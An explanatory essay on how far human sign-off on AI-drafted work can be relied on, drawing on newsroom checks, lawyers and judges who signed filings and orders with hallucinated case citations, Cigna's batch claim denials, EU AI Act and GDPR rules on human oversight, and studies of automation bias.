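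At *Fjell-Ljom*, a small local paper in the mountain town of Røros, journalists have tried AI on a wider range of tasks since January 2026, including drafting stories and summarizing documents. Its editor, Vold (2026), reports in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test") that the models invented quotes, mixed up dates and sums, lost important context and drew conclusions more confidently than the sources justified. When the journalists asked for a summary of the minutes of a meeting, which contained no quotes, the answer several times included invented ones, though their content was not exactly wrong.

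A checker who has the meeting minutes can quickly catch an invented quote by searching for the words. *Fjell-Ljom* reduced the problem by having the model check the quotes in its own answer. Missing context takes much longer to find, because the checker has to read the minutes herself and decide what mattered. If the minutes are incomplete, she may have to call people who were at the meeting, which means redoing the reporting, so the AI saves her little more than the typing.

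To check CNET's compound interest article properly, an editor would have had to redo each calculation, look up how the savings products worked and compare the text with what other sites had published. That could easily take as long as writing the article. An editor who spent five minutes on it could fix the style and truthfully say she had reviewed it, without having done any of these checks.

Newsrooms can automate some of the checking. VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses AI to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. This spares journalists some obvious failures, but they still have to look for errors the second model missed.

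*Fjell-Ljom* leaves the final decision to a human when a task requires journalistic judgment or an assessment of sources, or when a mistake would do serious harm. It also runs its models on its own computer. They change only when the paper replaces them, so experience with a model's mistakes stays useful for longer. But Vold acknowledges the paper has not yet built systematic tests it can repeat after a change.

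### When review replaces the label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organizations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or manipulated by AI. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Act's timetable, this rule began to apply on August 2, 2026. The exemption covers only text, so an editor's approval does not remove the duty to disclose that an image or recording is a deepfake.

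The Act does not define how thorough the review must be or how many errors it must catch. The European Commission published the first draft of its voluntary code of practice on labeling in December 2025. Under that draft, publishers relying on the exemption would document their review. Such records could help a regulator tell a real review from a quick glance, but they do not help readers unless the publisher makes them public.

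CNET's articles show how little the exemption might require. If a European publisher ran similar explainers today, and if they counted as informing the public on a matter of public interest, it could argue that it owed readers no label because, as at CNET, editors had worked on every article and the company stood behind them. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept a review that missed so many errors, but the regulator would probably learn of the problem only after someone had found them.

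The publisher of an exempt article need not tell readers about the review either. A reader will probably trust the article as much as one that a journalist wrote, because it looks like any other news story. Suppose she expects 3% of such stories to contain a serious error, while 10% of the AI's drafts do, and the editor approves 98% of the sound drafts. If the editor also approves 20% of the faulty drafts, 2.2% of the published stories will contain a serious error, slightly fewer than she expects, and a label might only have put her off accurate news. If the editor approves 60% of the faulty drafts, the publisher could still claim the exemption, but 6.4% of the stories will contain a serious error, more than twice what she expects, and she has no reason to be on her guard.

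Readers do gain someone to hold responsible. They can ask a named publisher for a correction, and a publisher that expects complaints has a reason to check its articles. Participants in the study by Prajod and colleagues valued having an address where they could report errors, for much the same reason. But readers complain only about errors they notice, and a saver who believed the compound interest article would not have known to complain.

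The exemption could also change what an AI label means. If publishers use it widely, most remaining labels will be on text that nobody reviewed, which would make them a more useful warning. But readers would have to know about the exemption to interpret the labels this way, and many would probably take them to mean only that AI was involved.

A publisher that qualifies for the exemption can still disclose the AI and describe what its editor checked. In Prajod and colleagues' study, 24 of the 34 participants wanted governments to regulate AI disclosures in news, which suggests that some readers would welcome voluntary disclosure. But in Trusting News' survey, more readers lost trust in a story than gained it after seeing such a disclosure, so a publisher that discloses voluntarily may lose some trust that a competitor keeps by not disclosing.

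## Lawyers and judges who sign documents drafted with AI

A lawyer who signs a faulty court filing can be personally penalized, which seldom happens to an editor who approves a faulty AI-written article. Under Rule 11, which applies to civil cases in US federal courts, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that they believe, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," that its legal arguments have a basis in the law. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes signing and filing a document as making this statement to the court, and judges can punish people whose filings fall short. State courts hold lawyers to similar promises. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025) reports that a Texas state judge told a lawyer whose motion misrepresented at least six cases, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature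 as a sworn officer of the court."

A lawyer who signs a document therefore promises that they have checked it and honestly believe what it says, which is more than most people promise when they sign off on something. But the rule does not list the steps a reasonable inquiry requires, and a lawyer who makes one and still misses an error has not broken the promise.

Judges have good reasons to rely on a lawyer's signature. A brief may cite dozens of earlier decisions, and a judge who looked up every one would be repeating much of the lawyer's work. In Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a federal judge with one of the country's busiest dockets writes that "there are scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations." Judges also expect the opposing lawyer to look for weaknesses, and court decisions are public, so that lawyer can check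 the citations. Before language models, a case name with a volume and page number was decent evidence that somebody had found the decision, but a model can now produce such a citation for a case that does not exist.

### A brief that passed through two law firms

The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to decide which documents the insurer had to hand over. His sanctions order and the lawyers' sworn declarations show how the false citations passed from one person to the next.

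On April 9, 2025, a senior partner at Ellis George, who was preparing for another trial, emailed K&L Gates an outline for a ten-page brief. He had researched it partly with Google's Gemini and two AI tools made for lawyers, but he didn't tell his colleagues.

| Lawyer | What he checked | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis George partner, writing the outline | None of its citations | His notes reflected current law |
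| K&L Gates associate, drafting the brief | The cases he had found himself | The partner's citations had already been checked |
| K&L Gates partner, commenting on the draft | The request and the factual examples | Someone would check the citations before filing |
| Ellis George partner, signing the brief | None of its citations | Someone had checked them |

The partner who signed the brief had originally supplied the AI's citations. Another firm had worked on the draft before it came back to him, so he had some reason to think that somebody had looked them up.

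About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner wrote that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and looked some of them up. He could not find one of the cases, and a long quotation attributed to another was not in that decision. He asked the lawyers about both that afternoon. About two hours later they filed a new version that fixed those two problems but left about half a dozen others. The associate wrote in an email that the two references had been "inadvertently included." The lawyers disclosed the AI use and checked every citation only after Wilner demanded sworn explanations. They then reported a second nonexistent case, which he had not flagged.

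Wilner found the problem because the false authorities interested him enough that he looked them up. A random spot check would probably have worked too, because nine of the 27 citations were bad. Checking five would have turned up at least one bad citation about 89% of the time. If only one citation had been bad, the same check would have found it 19% of the time.

Wilner struck the plaintiff's briefs, denied her access to the documents she had asked for and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. K&L Gates had to pay even though it had argued that it used no AI and neither signed nor filed the brief. Wilner found the lawyers' collective conduct reckless, but he accepted their apologies and did not penalize anyone individually. He was most alarmed that he had nearly put the invented material into a judicial order.

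### An order that cited cases nobody could have read

A Georgia trial court had already issued such an order when it refused to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce, relying on two cases that did not exist. Shahid had argued that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice of the case by publication. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that the order "purports to have been prepared" by the husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. American trial judges often have the winning side draft an order for them to sign. The appeals court did not determine who had put the cases into the order, and it suspected that AI was involved but could not confirm it.

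When the judge adopted the two citations, they went from being one side's argument, which a judge is supposed to test, to being part of a ruling, and appeals courts presume that trial courts follow the law. That presumption mattered here because Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one the appeals court normally would not have reviewed the trial court's findings on the evidence. She overcame the presumption by pointing out that the cases did not exist, and the order might have stood if she hadn't noticed.

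The husband's lawyer did not respond to this point. Eleven of the 15 citations in her own appeal brief were to cases that did not exist or had nothing to do with the argument, and she used one of the 11 to support a request for legal fees. The appeals court fined her $2,500, the most it could, threw out the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

### Two federal judges who withdrew their orders

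In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and contained fake quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The opinion was on the public docket for three weeks before the company's lawyer wrote to the court about the errors. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone. His office's policy forbade this, but he had only communicated it verbally.

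In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked him to correct it. ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* reports that he at first attributed the problems only to "clerical errors." In October, Wingate (2025) disclosed that the clerk had used AI.

Both judges said that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation checks, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket by mistake. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that both had signed the rulings. If so, two documents that had skipped the usual review carried a judge's signature, and neither judge's letter explains how this happened. Readers of the docket would have taken the rulings for finished orders.

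Neals has since put his policy in writing. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff print each cited case and attach it to the final draft. The printouts let the judge see that a case exists without taking a clerk's word for it, but he still has to read the case to know whether it supports the ruling.

Rule 11 applies to lawyers and litigants, not to judges. Senator Chuck Grassley had asked both judges for explanations. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he argued that judges should be as accountable as lawyers, who cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

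### How several signatures can rest on no check

These cases can be put together into a single chain:

1. A lawyer gets a citation from an AI tool sold by a trusted legal publisher and assumes the publisher has made sure that it is real.
2. A colleague receives it in the lawyer's outline and sees a respected lawyer's research, with no sign of the AI.
3. The lawyer who signs the brief sees a draft that other lawyers have worked on.
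4. The judge sees a signed brief, and perhaps a proposed order that cites the same case.
5. The appeals court sees a judge's ruling, which it presumes to be sound.
6. Later lawyers find the case in a court's decision and cite it themselves.

At each step the citation looks more trustworthy, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Each person's assumption is fairly sensible, since lawyers could not work together if they rechecked everything their colleagues sent them. But the first assumption is risky. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 in which AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools are probably better. The last step worried both federal judges, who said they had removed their orders from public view partly so that nobody would cite them.

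Suppose four people handle a document, and each skips the check nine times out of ten because they think the others have probably done it. If their decisions are independent, all four will skip it about 66% of the time. A reader who sees four names will probably assume this almost never happens.

Courts treat each signature as a separate promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for one company had violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated authority that nobody had checked, though it spared one of them further sanctions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute. Sparing him may be fair, but the court could infer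 very little from his name on the brief.

### Whether penalties make lawyers check

The threat of punishment has not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries involving lawyers in a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It found four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026, up to October 12. Lawyers were also using AI much more over this period, so without the penalties there might have been even more cases.

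The penalties are usually modest. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 listed a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of over $110,000. Some judges impose no penalty. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge hearing a case in Delaware, only warned a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review.

Suppose a citation check takes two hours and costs a lawyer $800. If the lawyer worries only about a $3,000 penalty, checking saves money only when the chance of getting caught with a false citation is above 27%. If the lawyer would also lose clients and reputation, for a total loss of $50,000, the threshold drops to 1.6%. As AI tools make fewer mistakes, lawyers are less likely to get caught with one, so they have less financial reason to check for the mistakes that remain.

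Liability also prompts signers to check a document only if they think it still needs checking. The partner who signed the *Lacey* brief had read the California bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to verify his sources, but he assumed that others had done it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar lapse in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*. The lawyer who signed that brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

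After a mistake, fear of punishment can make lawyers less honest. Brinsa also describes a federal government lawyer who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake but didn't disclose that AI had fabricated quotations in it. The Justice Department's internal watchdog found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor. Some courts try to counter this by giving lighter penalties to lawyers who admit their mistakes. In a 2026 case that Vaquill AI quotes, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the sanctions would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

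### Why the count of cases is not an error rate

The database belongs to Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. It had 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number per quarter has fallen this year, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The recent figures may still rise, because some cases seem to be added late. The total grew by 150 between mid-October and late November, but only 117 cases are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to be from earlier quarters.

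Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, fewer false citations are reaching judges because fewer appear in the drafts, and lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before.

He also thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered." Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. That rate is a poor measure of how reliable a lawyer's signature is, because nobody knows how many of the 40 million cases involved AI, and many would have ended without a brief that cited any law. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers court decisions that address the problem, so it leaves out every false citation that no court noticed or wrote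 about. Most of the US entries, 885 of 1,492, involve people who represented themselves.

Even a complete list of the false citations that lawyers filed would not give their false-pass rate, the share of faulty drafts they sign, because it would omit the false citations they caught before filing. If every faulty filing had led to one of the 587 entries, those entries could have come from about 650 faulty drafts, of which lawyers signed 90%, or from 58,700, of which they signed 1%. Courts could provide some of the missing data by recording the false citations they find, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts acknowledges that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally.

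### What an opposing lawyer will and won't find

Perhaps the signature matters less than having an opponent who wants to prove the signer wrong. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, the defendants identified false citations within five days. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opposing lawyer noticed six invented cases in the opening brief. Judges sometimes reward this work. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

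Opposing lawyers can look for mistakes in a filing, which is an advantage over medicine, where no opponent checks a diagnosis. But this check works only if the opponent has the time, the skill and a chance to reply. In *Lacey*, both sides filed at the same time and could not answer each other. Many people face a lawyer without one of their own. Even a capable opponent may not report everything. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight misused authorities in one motion and waited to see how the other side would respond. The other side pointed out one nonexistent quotation. Its lawyers may have noticed more problems but decided that the rest weren't worth the space.

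Some errors are also much harder to find than others:

| Error | How to find it | Would an opponent expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Search for it | Usually, if they check |
| The quotation is invented | Search the text of the decision | Usually, if they check |
| A real case does not support the argument | Read the decision | Often, if it matters to the outcome |
| The brief leaves out a good argument | Research the question again | Rarely |
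| The brief misstates the client's own records | Compare it with the records | Only if they have the records |

AI errors may be shifting toward the types lower in this table. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law, which are harder to spot. When challenged in *Leiske v. Kidd*, the plaintiffs' lawyer deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A search for invented quotations would then have found nothing. UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited." The rule is more specific than Rule 11, but it mainly targets the errors that are easiest to catch.

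The hardest error to discover in an AI-drafted brief is a missing argument. American lawyers generally have to tell the court about binding decisions that go directly against them, but they don't have to make the other side's case. If an AI overlooks a client's best argument and the lawyer signs the brief, the opponent benefits from staying quiet, and the client will probably never find out.

The same incentive affects who reports errors in judges' orders. In Georgia, New Jersey and Mississippi, the side that lost the ruling pointed out the mistakes. The winning side had little to gain from raising them.

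Much legal work never goes before a court. When a lawyer approves an AI-drafted contract or will, no opponent checks the law behind it, and a mistake may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute or the client dies.

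## Officials and insurers who approve automated decisions

In court, an opposing lawyer has a reason to look for errors that the signer missed. When an insurer refuses a claim or an agency refuses a benefit, often only the person refused has a reason to look, and they may know nothing about how the decision was made except that somebody signed it.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received such a refusal from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A $350 blood test in 2021 had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, signed a letter refusing to pay for the test because it was not "medically necessary." ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, found that the director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

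### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna's review system, PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), used a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged mismatches. Former employees said that medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

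According to company records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time over the same period.

A doctor who sees only a list of mismatches has almost no way to tell a wrong denial from a right one, so her approval barely changes the software's error rate. Nobody outside Cigna knows that rate, and many of the denials may have been correct. PXDX was also much simpler than today's AI, since Cigna built it more than a decade before the investigation.

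Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It pointed out that these reviews happened after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm."

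The system depended on fast sign-offs to save money. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim than to review it. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It expected to deny over 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million. That was roughly $135 per denial, less than a normal review could have cost.

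### The lawsuit and California's response

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. They alleged that one of them learned only from ProPublica's article that Cigna had been using PXDX, according to the summary of their complaint in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The letters had not let patients tell whether a doctor had evaluated their claim or only clicked to approve the decision.

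In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six plaintiffs could not show PXDX had denied their claims. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let other plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, because Cigna's terms required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so he did not decide whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

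The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed to finish their arguments on that question by March 15, 2027. They are sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut.

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. The professional must consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, which a doctor cannot do in 1.2 seconds. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) notes that the law applies to reviews before and after treatment, and that it covers AI, algorithms and any "other software tool." An insurer would therefore gain little by arguing that its software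 is not an algorithm.

Enforcing this is harder. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*, the state's Department of Managed Health Care audits insurers' denial rates and can fine them. A jump in denials might expose a system like PXDX, but a denial rate, like an approval rate, cannot show whether anyone read the files. Records of how long reviewers spent on each claim would be more useful, and so would reviewing a random sample of denials again.

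### When European law treats a decision as human

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company's duties can depend on whether a person took a real part in a decision. Since May 2018, the article has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to or that a law permits. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

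Organizations might try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve." Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would plainly fail this standard, although the GDPR did not cover van Terheyden's blood test.

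In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case in which the human and the software belonged to different companies. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, the lender refused almost every applicant with a poor score. If SCHUFA had won, Article 22 of the GDPR would not have applied to the company that understood the score, and the lender might have been unable to explain it.

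This approach is practical because a court can compare scores with outcomes without knowing what a loan officer was thinking. But the comparison measures dependence on the scores and can't show whether the officer was careless. An officer who studied every file and nearly always found the score justified would have the same record as one who followed the scores without studying any files. The court also did not specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

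Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes the reviewer's job in more detail for high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, interpreting and overriding their outputs, stopping them, and remaining aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness may not help much, since physicians in the Pakistani trial of AI-assisted diagnosis anchored on faulty suggestions despite their training.

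Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The checks need to be separate because a second person who merely accepts the first one's verdict adds nothing. However, EU or national law can waive the rule if it would be disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

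Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, when Article 50(4), on labeling AI-written news, began to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing Article 14 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies to comply. She complains that nobody has told companies exactly how to do so, and argues that people who override an AI get penalized for it.

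### Rules that ask too much of reviewers

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them depend on people recognizing when an algorithm is wrong, which people are bad at. Officials accept bad recommendations, and when they overrule the algorithm they often make the decision worse.

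He adds that ineffective oversight can do more damage than failing to catch errors. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can reassure people who would otherwise object by promising that officials will have the final say.

Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 3% of eligible applicants, and an algorithm would wrongly refuse 10%. The agency proposes to use the algorithm and have officials review every refusal. If legislators believe the officials will catch 80% of the wrong refusals, they expect only 2% of eligible applicants to be wrongly refused, and they approve the plan. But if the officials catch only 40%, the true figure is 6%, twice as high as before. Had the legislators known how many wrong refusals the officials would miss, they would have kept the old system or fixed the algorithm first.

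Requiring a human to approve an algorithm's decisions can lead legislators to trust the algorithm without evidence that the oversight works. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works and get public approval before they start. That would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the official who has to catch the errors. It would also take time, and the agency would need to update the evidence whenever it changed the algorithm.

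### Teachers who checked an AI's marks

Much of Green's argument depends on how well people with training can check an AI's work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a preset mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The teachers then marked the exercise themselves.

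The preset mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four answers right and deserved 8, and in the lenient version, one right and deserved 2. The table shows the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark.

| Preset mark | Fair mark | Distance when a colleague gave the preset mark | Distance when an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
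| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.2 points. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, which makes the remaining error 22% larger. When the mark was too lenient, the supposed source made no detectable difference to their corrections.

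The effect of the AI label was smaller than the average error in teachers' marks under either label. The preset mark of 5 was three points off, and teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, but their marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average. The experiment had no group without a preset mark, so it cannot show how much of this error came from anchoring on the 5. But a school that relied on these teachers to correct its AI's marks would keep a large part of the AI's error.

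The reason the label mattered is less clear. The researchers suggest that teachers let harsh marks stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. But on average, the teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI even when the mark was harsh, which fits poorly with this explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so some may have been justifying those marks.

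The stakes were also low, since no real student would receive the mark and the only reward was a donation of half a euro to charity. If the same pattern holds for insurers and benefits offices, reviewers will correct an overly strict decision less when it comes from an AI than from a colleague. Nobody has shown that it does, and a claims reviewer whose employer saves money on every denial has other reasons to let it stand.

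In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) report three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. They found no sign that participants followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source if it matched group stereotypes. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had falsely accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

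Green's criticism of oversight policies still applies, because an official who trusts an algorithm only as much as a human expert can follow wrong advice from either.

### The promise that a human will check

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek study, told Monash University's *AI blind spot* that the standard reassurance about AI is "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work." In an online experiment with people in Japan, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2021, Naomi Aoki tested whether this reassures people. Participants trusted the use of AI to prepare nursing care plans more when they were told that humans would remain part of the decision.

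An earlier experiment by Aoki suggests that people's need for this reassurance varies. Participants trusted a government chatbot's answers about parental support less than its answers about sorting household waste. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment in which people thought AI was a more legitimate part of government if it supported human decision-makers than if it replaced them. They consistently considered fully automated decisions illegitimate.

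These results differ from those of the experiments on chatbot medical advice, where adding a doctor to the label did not detectably increase trust. The wording may explain the difference, since promising that humans will take part in the decision offers more than saying that a doctor revised some text. People may also care more about human involvement when a public body has power over them and they cannot go elsewhere.

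Aoki measured people's initial trust in a service they had only read about. Like most citizens, her participants could not observe whether the human in the loop corrected anything. A government can therefore gain this trust by announcing a review before anyone knows whether it works. Her experiment did not establish how many errors people expect the humans to catch, so it is unclear whether the promise misleads them.

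### Who takes the blame

When an approved decision goes wrong, the public often blames the person who approved it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame, even if they had little control, and so protect the technology and the organization behind it.

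One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The operators received much of the blame, although the design of the control room had misled them. In her other main example, the crew of Air France Flight 447 had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. Automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, but many accounts of the crash focused on the crew's mistakes.

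An official who approves an algorithm's decisions can end up in the same position. She may have 200 cases a day, no access to the data behind each score and a manager who questions every override. Because she formally had the final say, an inquiry may conclude that she failed to use it. If the agency responds by replacing or retraining her, the algorithm will keep making the same errors.

Cigna's case only partly fits this. The medical directors' names were on the letters, and ProPublica published several of them. But the patients sued the company, not its doctors, over how it designed the review. A signature does not have to shield an organization if courts and regulators look at the conditions under which people signed.

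### What a human can add without being more accurate

The best reply to Green and Elish is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a human can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the person affected with dignity. A person who is denied a benefit may reasonably want all three, even if the official is no more accurate than the software.

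Discretion has value because rules and scores leave things out. Some of the Greek teachers made this point in their comments at the end of the survey by Goulas and colleagues. One asked whether an AI could know that a student had been ill or had missed lessons because the teacher was absent. Another described a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. Raising her mark would make the teacher less accurate by the study's measure, but many people would think it was right. Discretion also lets officials favor people they like, so it works best when they have to give reasons that someone else can check.

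A requirement for human review can also give people something to enforce when a company ignores it. Drozd let the case against Cigna continue because the company's terms had promised a doctor's evaluation. The patients would have had a weaker claim if the terms had promised only an automated check.

An appeal is the most concrete of these benefits, but van Terheyden had to go through two reviews to win his. A different Cigna doctor first upheld the denial because his records did not show a "previously documented Vitamin D deficiency," although the test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency. He then asked for an external review, and seven months after the test, a doctor who did not work for Cigna read his record and found the test medically necessary. Cigna paid. Van Terheyden is a physician himself and was unusually persistent.

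ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would contest a PXDX denial. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older Americans, appealed more often. A congressional committee chair quoted in a later ProPublica article said they appealed about one in five refusals to authorize treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of every 100 refusals, appeals therefore reversed about 16, and members left about 80 uncontested. Most of those 80 may have been correct, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if even a quarter were wrong, 20 wrong refusals stood, more than appeals reversed.

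Appeals, discretion and accountability all require a person with the time, information and authority to change the result. Cigna's batch signatures provided none of these, so the reply does not apply to the human involvement its patients got. Patients can also have a right of appeal without anyone signing the original decision. An insurer could tell them that software had rejected their claim and that a doctor would read the file if they asked. They would then have a better reason to appeal than if they believed a doctor had already read it. In Europe, if a court accepted a quick signature as real human involvement, the person refused would also lose the protections that Article 22 attaches to an openly automated decision.

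## Mathematicians who vouch for AI proofs

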